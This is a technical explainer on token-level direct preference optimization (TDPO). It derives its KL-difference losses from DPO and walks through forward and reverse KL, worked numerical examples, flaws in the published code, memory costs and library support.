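# Token-level KL terms in direct preference optimization (TDPO and its variants)

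## DPO and the two directions of KL divergence

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgments about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate model of human preferences and then optimize the language model against it. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed token-level direct preference optimization (TDPO) in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*. TDPO keeps DPO's data and most of its loss function, but adds a term that uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model has moved from its starting point at every token of both answers. The added term aims to improve the balance between the quality and variety of answers. KL divergence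 has two directions that behave quite differently, and TDPO's added term uses the opposite direction from the one in DPO's derivation.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The prefix for each position in a response is the prompt x and the response tokens before that position. Given the prefix, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of tokens. These probabilities sum to one and form the next-token distribution. The probability of a whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its prefix. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01.

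Training uses two models. The policy, π_θ, is the model being trained. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the initial policy, normally taken after supervised fine-tuning on good example answers. Each training example is a preference pair: a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. In the standard recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model generates both responses and a human picks the better one. Developers often prefer to reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model. If that model is unavailable, the recipe is to fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference, so that the reference more closely resembles the source of the data.

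DPO learns from comparisons rather than scores because a rater may know which of two answers is safer or more accurate without knowing whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as Zhao (2026) puts it in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*.

To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimize, DPO borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

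P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation below depends on that. The model is a crude description of people, and Zhao lists fatigue, expertise and disagreement about values among the things that a single scalar leaves out.

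### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ), with y sampled from π_θ.

The first term rewards good responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a learned reward is only accurate near the kind of text it was fitted on, and because an unpenalized policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

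DPO gets from this objective to a loss on preference pairs in three steps. The first is to solve the problem on paper. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one. For a given prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL( π_θ ‖ π_r ). Z(x) doesn't depend on π_θ, so the objective is highest when the KL is zero, and the optimal policy is therefore π_r.

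Nobody can use that formula directly, because Z(x) runs over every string the model could write. So the second step reads it backwards and solves for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The third step substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. It would not cancel if the normalizer depended on anything that differed between the responses.

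For example, suppose there are two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The reweighted values are 1.36 and 0.5, so Z is 1.86 and the optimal probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The difference between the two log-ratios, log(0.73/0.5) − log(0.27/0.5), is 1, which equals the reward difference and can be calculated from these probabilities without knowing Z.

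What remains is to replace the unknown optimal policy with the one under training and fit it by maximum likelihood. That gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ(u) ], where

u = β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

The log-ratio margin u starts at zero because the policy and reference model are initially the same, and training increases it. The gradient of the loss for one pair is −β σ(−u) times the difference between the gradients of log π_θ(y_w|x) and log π_θ(y_l|x). An update therefore raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly get the most weight.

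### What β does

In the derivation, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. If raters prefer the chosen response 88 percent of the time, the loss is minimized at u = 2, so the raw log-ratios must differ by 2/β. At β = 0.5 the difference is 4, which shifts the relative odds of the two responses by a factor of about 55. At β = 0.1, the value Zeng and colleagues used for DPO in one of their experiments, the difference is 20 and the factor is close to half a billion.

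A smaller β gives softer updates at the start of training, but it anchors the policy less tightly to the reference distribution. Some accounts reverse the second point, including *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which states that smaller values of β give both softer updates and tighter anchoring. The paper's own gradient formula shows why the tighter anchoring does not follow. β appears in the formula both as a multiplier and inside the sigmoid. At the start of training the weight on a pair is β/2, so β = 0.5 gives five times the weight of β = 0.1. Once the raw log-ratios differ by 10, the weight has fallen to about 0.003 at β = 0.5 but is still 0.027 at β = 0.1, so the smaller β keeps pushing the policy for much longer.

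Most datasets hold one label per pair rather than a preference probability such as 88 percent. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as u grows and has no minimum at any finite u. β then controls how quickly the gradient shrinks as u grows.

### A constraint that nobody computes

For each preference pair, the DPO loss uses the log-probabilities of two responses under the policy and the reference model. Training never computes a KL divergence. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit, present only through the reference model in the denominators of the log-ratios. RLHF instead samples new responses from the policy during training and penalizes each one by its log-ratio, so the penalty applies to the policy's own outputs.

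This matters because the loss contains only the responses in the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with three possible responses, of which the reference model can produce only the first two. In a simplified version, the reference model gives those two responses probability 0.5 each, and training moves the policy to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Both log-ratios fall by the same amount, so u for the pair is still zero. But the policy now produces the third response half the time, and the reference model never does, so the KL in RLHF's objective is infinite. In the full counterexample, the policy's implied rewards for the first two responses are accurate to within any chosen tolerance, and the remaining probability still goes to the third.

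A real language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the divergence would be large but finite, which is still a weakness. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise points out that the DPO loss permits an arbitrary policy on outputs missing from the preference data. DPO and RLHF optimize the same thing when the implied reward is right for every response, which Song and colleagues call unrealistic for anything learned from a finite sample. To address this, they sample from the policy during training and add the missing KL explicitly. TDPO also adds an explicit KL, but it takes no new samples and uses the other direction.

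### Forward and reverse KL

For two distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(j) log( P(j)/Q(j) ), summed over all outcomes j.

KL divergence is an average log-ratio of two distributions, taken under the first, so their order matters. In this setting, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), averaged under the policy, is the reverse KL. It appears in the RLHF objective, from which DPO is derived. KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), averaged under the reference model, is the forward KL.

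For example, suppose the reference model's next-token probabilities after "a cup of" are 0.49 for "tea", 0.49 for "coffee" and 0.02 for "gravel". One policy gives "coffee" almost no probability, while another keeps both drinks likely but makes "gravel" much more likely than the reference model does.

| Policy | tea | coffee | gravel | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops coffee | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
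| Adds gravel | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.27 |

The first policy is much worse than the second by forward KL but better by reverse KL. If coffee's probability falls further, to 0.0001, and tea's rises by the same amount, forward KL climbs to 3.82 while reverse KL barely moves, to 0.68. Forward KL weights each token's log-ratio by the token's probability under the reference model. For coffee that weight stays at 0.49 however rare coffee becomes in the policy, while the log-ratio grows without limit. Reverse KL uses the policy's probability as the weight, so a token that the policy almost never produces adds almost nothing.

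Forward KL is called mode-covering because a policy that minimizes it has to keep some probability on everything the reference model might say. Reverse KL is called mode-seeking because it can stay low even if the policy drops a whole mode (a cluster of likely outcomes), as long as the policy avoids outputs that are improbable under the reference model. The mode-covering property does not guarantee that a forward KL term in the loss will preserve variety in practice.

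The two directions also differ noticeably only when the policy and the reference model are far enough apart. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, point out that when the two distributions are close, the gradients of forward and reverse KL agree to first order. In the example above, a policy with probabilities 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 has a KL of 0.0002 in either direction. DPO training starts with the policy identical to the reference model, so any difference due to the choice of direction can appear only after the policy has moved.

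### From single tokens to whole responses

Running both models on the prefix and summing over the vocabulary gives the exact KL divergence at a single position, in either direction. Computing it exactly over whole responses is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 strings of just 20 tokens.

The chain rule for KL connects the two levels. For the reverse direction,

KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) = E[ Σ_t KL( π_θ(·|prefix_t) ‖ π_ref(·|prefix_t) ) ], with the response, and so every prefix, sampled from π_θ.

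The sequence-level KL is the sum of the KLs between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the log-ratio of the two models is too. Each term in that sum depends only on the text up to its own position, and averaging the term over the next token gives the KL at that position.

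The forward version has the same form with the two models swapped, so its prefixes must be sampled from the reference model. Zucchet and Linderman stress that a sequence-level divergence determines which model generates the text, but a token-level one does not. The choice of model can make a large difference. Suppose the reference model opens with token A 90 percent of the time and token B otherwise, while the policy opens with A 10 percent of the time and B otherwise. Suppose also that their next-token distributions are identical after A and have a KL of 2, in both directions, after B. The first position contributes 1.76 in either direction. The second contributes 0.2 to the forward KL, because the reference model rarely generates B, and 1.8 to the reverse KL.

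Zeng and colleagues use the sum inside the expectation, called the sequential KL. They compute the KL at each position of a given response and add the results. In the example, a response that opens with A has a sequential KL of 1.76, and one that opens with B has 3.76. Each value measures how much the two models' predictions differ along that one response, which is not the same as the KL between the models.

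On preference data those paths come from a fixed file. If the reference model wrote both responses in every pair, then averaging the forward sequential KL over chosen and rejected responses together estimates the true forward KL. Averaging over the rejected ones alone measures how far the policy has drifted along texts that raters disliked, which is useful to know and which the DPO loss does not measure. The margin u uses only the probabilities of the tokens that occur in the two responses. It can grow because the chosen response has become more likely or because the rejected one has become less likely. The first change can add only a limited amount to u, since no probability exceeds one, while the second can add any amount. This leaves room for an imbalance, which is where Zeng and colleagues start. They ask whether DPO lets the policy drift away from the reference model faster on rejected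 responses than on chosen ones, and they suspect that the mode-seeking reverse KL behind DPO contributes to the imbalance.

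## The TDPO losses and how they are computed

TDPO compares how far the policy has moved from the reference model on the two responses in each preference pair, and raises the loss when the policy has moved further on the rejected response than on the chosen one.

### Definitions

For a response y of T tokens, the sequential KL is

D(y) = Σ_t KL( π_ref(·|prefix_t) ‖ π_θ(·|prefix_t) ), summed over t = 1, …, T.

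Zeng and colleagues define sequential KL for any two models in either order, but both of their losses use the forward order shown here. The last token of a response is an end-of-text marker, so a change in the policy's tendency to stop at that point also contributes to D(y). D(y) is a sum, not an average, so it grows with length. At 0.02 per position, a 100-token response has a sequential KL of 2 and a 300-token response has 6.

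The KL difference compares the two responses in a pair:

δ = β D(y_l) − β D(y_w).

TDPO1 subtracts it from DPO's log-ratio margin u:

L_TDPO1 = −E[ log σ(u − δ) ].

The subtraction is derived from a token-level version of the objective behind DPO. If the policy has moved equally far on both responses, δ is zero and the loss for that pair is the DPO loss. If it has moved further on the rejected response, δ is positive and the loss is higher than DPO's.

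TDPO2, the version that Zeng and colleagues recommend, makes two changes:

L_TDPO2 = −E[ log σ(u − αδ₂) ], where δ₂ = β D(y_l) − sg( β D(y_w) ).

The stop-gradient operator sg leaves a term's value unchanged but treats the term as a constant during differentiation. Zeng and colleagues added it because the gradient of TDPO1 tends to increase the chosen response's KL. The coefficient α weights the KL difference relative to u, and α = 0 gives DPO.

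δ and δ₂ always have the same value, so with α = 1, TDPO1 and TDPO2 have the same loss for a given policy but different gradients. Omitting the stop-gradient doesn't change the loss value at any one step, so a test for this mistake has to compare gradients.

### From logits to a loss

The training software joins the prompt to the chosen response and, separately, to the rejected response, and pads the shorter sequence with dummy tokens. It then passes both sequences through the policy and the reference model. At each position, each model outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. DPO needs the same four passes, so TDPO adds arithmetic but no extra passes.

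The logits at each position are scores for the next token, so the software shifts the text by one place to line up each set of logits with the token it predicts. It then applies log-softmax, which turns the logits into log-probabilities by subtracting from each one the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits at that position. A gather operation picks out the log-probability of the token in the response. The log-ratio for that token is the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's.

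At each position in the response, TDPO uses the log-probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, whereas DPO uses only those of the token that appears there. To compute the exact forward KL at that position, TDPO subtracts the policy's log-probability for each vocabulary token from the reference model's, multiplies the difference by the reference model's probability for that token, and sums the results.

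A mask then zeroes the values at prompt and padding positions, and a sum over positions gives one log-ratio and one sequential KL for each response. Finally, the code computes u and the KL difference, applies −log σ, and averages over the pairs in the batch.

Masking the padding is always necessary because the two responses usually have different lengths. Both sequences begin with the same prompt, so its log-ratios cancel in u and its KLs cancel in δ. The prompt mask therefore makes no difference in TDPO1. In TDPO2 the values still cancel, but the stop-gradient blocks the gradient only through the chosen copy's KLs. Without a prompt mask, the gradient through the rejected copy would penalize any change in how the policy predicts the prompt, even though the loss value would be the same.

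### A worked example

This example uses a vocabulary of three tokens, responses of two tokens, and β = 0.1. The reference model gives tokens 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at every position. The chosen response is token 1 twice, and the rejected response is token 2 twice.

At the first position both responses have the same prefix, and the policy's probabilities are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.2. At the second position they are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 in the chosen response, and 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15 in the rejected one.

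| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, position 1 | 0.095 | −0.182 |
| Log-ratio, position 2 | 0.182 | −1.792 |
| Log-ratio of the response | 0.278 | −1.974 |
| Forward KL, position 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Forward KL, position 2 | 0.021 | 0.360 |
| Sequential KL | 0.028 | 0.367 |

The log-ratios of the two responses differ by 2.252, so u is 0.225. The sequential KLs differ by 0.339, so δ is 0.034.

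| Loss | Value inside the sigmoid | Loss for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.225 | 0.587 |
| TDPO1 | 0.191 | 0.602 |
| TDPO2, α = 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.594 |

All three losses equal −log σ(0), or 0.693, at the start of training. The first position contributes 0.007 to both sequential KLs, so its contributions cancel in δ. Nearly all of δ comes from the second position of the rejected response, where the probability of token 2 falls from 0.3 to 0.05.

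The DPO loss depends on how much probability token 2 lost, but not on which tokens gained it. Suppose the policy's probabilities at that position were instead 0.1, 0.05 and 0.85. Token 2 still has 0.05, so u and the DPO loss don't change. But the policy now puts most of its probability on token 3, which had a probability of only 0.2 under the reference model. The KL at that position rises from 0.360 to 1.053, and the TDPO1 loss rises from 0.602 to 0.634.

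β has to multiply the KL difference as well as the log-ratios. If a programmer leaves it off the KL difference in the original example, the value inside the sigmoid becomes −0.114 and the TDPO1 loss becomes 0.752. That is worse than an untrained policy would score, even though this policy has learned to favor the chosen response.

### The published code

In an appendix, Zeng and colleagues print a short function that computes both losses. It follows most of the steps above but leaves out the one-place shift, the mask and the sum over positions. A programmer could shift the inputs before calling the function. The missing sum is a bigger problem because the formula sums over positions before applying −log σ, while the function applies −log σ to each position separately. For the worked example with TDPO2, the function would return two losses, 0.679 and 0.607, instead of the formula's single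 loss of 0.594.

This training objective differs from the one in the formula. It compares each token of the chosen response with the token at the same position in the rejected one, and those two tokens are usually only weakly related.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) deliberately propose a preference model of this kind in *TokenRatio*. In one of their two variants, the quantity inside the sigmoid at each position is the same as in the printed function's TDPO1 option. They criticize TDPO for still modeling preferences between whole responses, which is true of TDPO's formulas but not of the printed function taken literally.

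Zeng and colleagues also released a code repository. The printed function is only a sketch, so anyone reimplementing the method should start from the repository and check it against the formulas.

The printed function also has a numerical weakness. It uses log-softmax for the policy, but for the reference model it uses softmax and then takes the logarithm. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but softmax can underflow, rounding a very small probability to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The KL formula then multiplies zero by minus infinity, which gives NaN ("not a number"). One such token makes the sum over the vocabulary NaN, and therefore the whole loss.

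The risk of this failure depends on the number format. In 16-bit fp16, probabilities below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ round to zero, and a token whose logit is 18 below the highest one falls under that limit. In 32-bit arithmetic the gap has to be around 100, so the failure is much rarer. bfloat16, also a 16-bit format, covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers and is also fairly safe. The fix is to apply log-softmax to both models' logits, then exponentiate the reference model's result to get its probabilities. Log-softmax gives the unlikely token a finite value such as −20, which yields zero when multiplied by a probability of zero.

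### Memory

Computing the exact KL requires both models' logits over the full vocabulary at every position. Suppose a GPU processes eight sequences (four pairs) of 1,024 tokens each, with Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. One array of 32-bit logits takes 8 × 1,024 × 128,256 × 4 bytes, or about 4.2 GB.

The printed function can hold seven arrays of that size at once: the logits of both models, the policy's log-probabilities, the reference model's probabilities and log-probabilities, and two temporary arrays for the KL. Together they take about 29 GB, not counting the models or the gradients. In the original experiments, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, which have smaller vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, so each array would take about 1.6 GB for the same eight sequences.

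DPO also produces logits, but it can discard the reference model's logits once it has the log-probabilities of the response tokens. The trainer described in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation can therefore compute the reference model's log-probabilities for the entire dataset before training starts, and then doesn't need to keep the reference model in memory.

The shortcut doesn't work for TDPO, which needs the full next-token distribution at every position. Storing those distributions for 60,000 pairs, with 1,024 positions per sequence, would take about 63 TB, so in practice the reference model has to stay loaded and process every batch.

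Computing the KL for one block of positions at a time can reduce peak memory, since the KL at each position depends only on the logits at that position. Getting the full saving also requires recomputing each block when calculating gradients, which takes more time.

### Estimating the KL from one token

Nguyen and colleagues need the same KL at each position. They describe it and a related normalizer as "either computationally intractable or expensive" and use estimates instead. TDPO's KL can be computed exactly, because both models have already produced all the logits it needs, so the only real objection is the added computation.

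The estimate that needs the least computation uses a single token. Forward KL is an average under the reference model, so log(π_ref/π_θ) for one token drawn from that model is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it averages out to the exact KL over repeated draws. At the second position of the rejected response in the worked example, the possible estimates are −0.470, 1.792 and 0.288, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A single draw can be far off, but the probability-weighted average is the exact value, 0.360. The gradient of the estimate is also unbiased, because the reference model is frozen and the draw doesn't depend on the policy.

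The token already in the response can't replace one drawn from the reference model, because a person or another model may have written the response. Even if the reference model wrote both responses, a rater then sorted them into chosen and rejected, so the tokens in either group are no longer a random sample of what the reference model would write.

In the worked example, this version estimates the chosen response's sequential KL as −0.278, although a KL can't be negative. It estimates the rejected response's sequential KL as 1.974, more than five times the true value.

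For TDPO1, each estimate is the response's log-ratio with its sign reversed, so the estimated δ equals u. The value inside the sigmoid is then zero for every pair, regardless of the policy. The loss would stay at 0.693 and the policy would learn nothing.

A different one-token estimate, called K3, can't be negative. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to the methods in its training library, gives the formula for the reverse KL as r − log r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. This formula requires a token sampled from the current policy. If the token came from an older copy of the policy, a correction from the DeepSeek-V3.2 report multiplies the estimate by the current policy's probability for the token divided by the older copy's.

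For the forward KL, r is inverted and the token must be sampled from the reference model. If K3 is computed on the response's own tokens, it gives sequential KLs of 0.022 and 0.974 in the worked example. Both are positive, but δ is 0.095 instead of 0.034. The equivalent correction would require the probability of each token under the process that wrote the response. Nobody knows that probability for text written by people, or by a model that the dataset's creators didn't record.

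### Default settings and library support

Unless they state otherwise, Zeng and colleagues use these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| α | 0.5 |
| β | 0.1 |
| Batch size | 64 |
| Optimizer | RMSprop |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Warm-up | 150 steps, rising linearly from zero |

The learning rate controls the size of each update. RMSprop adjusts it for each parameter according to the size of recent gradients. Zeng and colleagues chose α = 0.5 after trying several values on movie reviews.

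For the original DPO experiments, Hugging Face lists the same β and batch size but a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the TDPO value. Its DPO trainer also defaults to 10⁻⁶, but with a different optimizer (AdamW) and no warm-up. Someone who compares TDPO at its published settings with DPO at the trainer's defaults therefore changes much more than the loss, and can't attribute a difference in the results to the KL term.

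Hugging Face's trainer also turns off dropout by default in both models. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training. The setting matters more for TDPO than for DPO because, with dropout on, the policy and the reference model would give different predictions even before the first update. The resulting random differences in the log-ratios can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel over a response. KL is never negative, so its per-token values would add up, and the total would tend to be larger for longer responses.

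Hugging Face lists 15 types of DPO loss for that trainer, and TDPO isn't among them. The trainer can compute a weighted sum of these losses, but this can't reproduce TDPO, because TDPO's KL difference is inside the sigmoid. EasyDeL, another training library, lists 12 types, and Twinkle's *DPO Loss* documentation lists four for its standard DPO loss. Neither list includes TDPO.

Two of Hugging Face's options are easy to confuse with TDPO. One is TPO (triple preference optimization), which trains on three responses per prompt. The other is the "forward_kl" setting, which selects a version of f-DPO, a method that replaces the logarithm in DPO's log-ratios with another function. For forward KL, that function is minus the ratio of the reference model's probability for the whole response to the policy's. The setting therefore never sums over the vocabulary and has no term for the KL at each position.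 In the worked example, it gives a loss of 0.422, compared with 0.602 for TDPO1.

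## Where the KL term comes from, and whether the derivation holds

Zeng and colleagues derived the KL term in TDPO1 by treating each token as a separate decision, rather than simply adding a penalty to DPO. The algebra is correct, but the derivation starts from a different objective than DPO and leads to a different policy. TDPO2 drops parts of the derivation.

### Text as a series of decisions

In a Markov decision process, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For text, the state s is the prefix and the action a is the next token. The new state s′ is the prefix with that token added, so the transition is deterministic. Zeng and colleagues assume that a response's reward r(x, y) is the sum of rewards R(s, a) for its tokens. This assumption doesn't restrict r, because the whole reward can be assigned to the last token.

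Three functions describe how well a policy π does from a given prefix:

- Q(s, a) is the expected reward from this point on if the next token is a and π writes the rest.
- V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over next tokens drawn from π.
- Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, which measures how much better a is than π's average choice.

The advantage averages zero under π at every prefix. TDPO uses all three functions for the reference model, written Q_ref, V_ref and Adv_ref.

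For example, suppose a response has two tokens, where the first is A or B and the second is X or Y. AX has a reward of 2, AY has a reward of 0, and BX and BY each have a reward of 1. The reference model chooses uniformly at each step, and β = 1. The average reward under the reference model is 1 after either first token, so A and B both have an advantage of zero. After A, X has an advantage of 1 and Y has an advantage of −1.

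### One step of improvement

At each prefix, TDPO's objective is to maximize

E[ Adv_ref(s, a) ] − β KL( π_θ(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s) ), with a sampled from π_θ.

The prefixes come from the dataset, and the policy generates only the next token. Zeng and colleagues took this idea from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

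The first lemma in the TDPO paper shows why this objective is reasonable. If a new policy's average advantage over the old one is at least zero at every prefix, its expected reward is at least as high. This follows because the difference in expected reward equals the expected sum of the old policy's advantages over text generated by the new policy. The objective's maximizer meets the lemma's condition. The reference model scores zero, so the maximizer scores at least zero, and its average advantage must be at least β times its KL divergence from the reference model, which is never negative.

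Their second lemma gives the maximizer. V_ref(s) is the same for every next token, so it drops out, leaving

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( Q_ref(s, a)/β ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the average of exp( Q_ref(s, a)/β ) under the reference model. DPO's optimal policy reweights whole responses in the same way. In the example, π* chooses X after A with probability 0.881. It still chooses A first with probability 0.5, because Q_ref is 1 for both first tokens. Its expected reward is 1.381, up from the reference model's 1.

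### The regret preference model

The Bradley–Terry model works with the rewards of whole responses, so the next step is to write those in terms of advantages. The advantage of a token equals its own reward plus the change in V that it causes:

Adv_ref(s, a) = R(s, a) + V_ref(s′) − V_ref(s).

Over a complete response, the changes in V add up to −V_ref(x), because no reward remains after the end-of-text marker. Therefore

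r(x, y) = V_ref(x) + Σ_t Adv_ref(s_t, y_t).

Two responses to the same prompt have the same V_ref(x), so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that a rater prefers one response then depends on the difference between the two sums of advantages.

Zeng and colleagues present this as an equivalence with the regret preference model of Knox and colleagues, in which people judge behavior by how each decision compares with what was possible. That model uses advantages under an optimal policy, but for complete responses to the same prompt, any policy's advantages give the same preference probabilities. The equivalence therefore adds no new claim about how people judge text. It requires complete responses because if the training software cuts off a long answer, V at the cut is generally not zero and the identity fails.

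### How a reverse KL produces a forward KL

The last step replaces the advantages with quantities that training can compute. Solving the formula for π* gives

Q_ref(s, a) = β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + β log Z(s).

In DPO, the normalizer depends only on the prompt and cancels between the two responses. Here Z(s) depends on the prefix, and the chosen and rejected responses soon have different prefixes. Zeng and colleagues cancel it within each response instead. V_ref(s) is the average of Q_ref(s, a) under the reference model, and averaging the right-hand side in the same way gives

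V_ref(s) = −β KL( π_ref(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) ) + β log Z(s).

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes Z(s):

Adv_ref(s, a) = β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + β KL( π_ref(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) ).

Summing over each response and taking the difference gives u − δ. TDPO1 then replaces the unknown π* with the policy being trained, as DPO does with its own optimal policy.

The KL in this formula is forward because V_ref is an average under the reference model. Zeng and colleagues describe TDPO1 as combining an explicit forward KL with DPO's implicit reverse KL. In the derivation, however, the objective's only penalty is the reverse KL, and the forward KL comes from eliminating Z(s).

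The equation for V_ref also shows what the forward KL measures:

β KL( π_ref(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) ) = β log Z(s) − V_ref(s).

V_ref(s) is the plain average of Q_ref. The other term, β log Z(s), is a soft value, a kind of average that gives more weight to higher values. After A, the soft value is 1.434 and the plain average is 1, so the KL is 0.434. After B, every continuation has reward 1, so both values are 1 and the KL is zero.

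Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, derives the same identity for reinforcement learning in which an older copy of the policy generates the training text and takes the place of the reference model. Zhang also shows that for large β the gap between the two values is approximately the variance of the rewards divided by 2β. At a single prefix, the same approximation uses the variance of Q_ref and gives a gap of 0.5 after A.

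At π*, the forward KL is larger at prefixes where the choice of next token matters more. Nguyen and colleagues similarly interpret the difference in KL between two prefixes as a relative cost of improving the policy. The derivation gives no reason for the chosen and rejected responses to have equal sequential KLs. δ at π* is −0.434 when a rater prefers AX to BX, and 0.434 when a rater prefers BX to AY. Balancing the two KLs therefore has to be justified in some other way, such as by experiments.

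### TDPO1 and DPO have different targets

The policy π* improves on the reference model by one step, but it doesn't maximize the sequence-level objective behind DPO. The sequence-level optimum chooses A with probability 0.607, while π* chooses it with probability 0.5. Both choose X after A with probability 0.881.

π* differs from the sequence-level optimum because π* is computed from the value of A under the reference model, whose continuations after A earn 1 on average. But π* usually generates X after A, so A is worth more than 1 under π*. The sequence-level optimum accounts for this.

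| Response | Reward | Log-ratio, π* | Sequential KL, π* | Log-ratio plus KL, π* | Log-ratio, sequence-level optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 2 | 0.566 | 0.434 | 1 | 0.760 |
| AY | 0 | −1.434 | 0.434 | −1 | −1.240 |
| BX or BY | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.240 |

Each of the last two columns equals the reward minus a constant, so TDPO1 at π* and DPO at the sequence-level optimum predict the same preferences. Both give the correct probability, 0.731, that AX is preferred to BX. Swapping the policies gives the wrong probability in both cases, 0.638 for DPO at π* and 0.807 for TDPO1 at the sequence-level optimum.

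With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO and TDPO1 would fit the same preferences equally well but learn different policies. The KL term in TDPO1 therefore changes the optimal policy rather than only regularizing training toward the same one.

DPO's target is the sequence-level optimum, so by definition it scores highest on the sequence-level objective. It scores 1.240, compared with 1.217 for π* and 1 for the reference model. The gap between DPO's target and π* is small here because β is large. At β = 0.1, the default in TDPO, π* still gives A a probability of 50 percent, while DPO's target gives it 99.99 percent. Their expected rewards are then about 1.5 and 2, respectively.

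TRPO avoids getting stuck in this way by recomputing the advantages after each policy update and repeating the improvement step. TDPO keeps the same reference model throughout training, so its derivation covers only one improvement step.

Zhang gives a general condition for the two kinds of target to agree. The logarithms of the per-prefix normalizers, computed from advantages, must have the same sum along every possible response to a prompt. For TDPO, that sum is the sequential KL at π*, so the two targets coincide only if δ is zero at π* for every pair. The extra term then contributes nothing to the loss at π*.

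### DPO already has a token-level derivation

A token-level version of DPO does not have to deal with Z(s) by adding a KL term. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), which Zeng and colleagues cite as concurrent work, starts from the same decision process and derives the ordinary DPO loss.

Their derivation uses V*(s), the highest expected reward obtainable from prefix s after subtracting the KL cost of all future tokens. In this derivation, π* is the policy that achieves V*, which is the sequence-level optimum, and it satisfies

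β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = R(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

Summing this over a response cancels the value after each token with the value before the next. The only value left is V*(x), which cancels between the two responses. In the example, V* is 1.240 at the start and 1.434 after A, so the log-ratio for A is 0.194. The log-ratio for X is 2 − 1.434 = 0.566, and the two add up to the 0.760 in the table.

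TDPO's advantage has the same form as the right-hand side of this equation, with V_ref in place of V*. Both add the change in value from one prefix to the next to the token's reward. Rafailov and colleagues use an older result that adding such terms, known as potential-based shaping, never changes which policy is optimal. The two derivations therefore use equivalent rewards, but TDPO's solves a one-step problem, while the 2024 derivation of DPO solves the full multi-step problem. V_ref doesn't satisfy the equation that links log-ratios to V*, and TDPO's KL term corrects for the difference.

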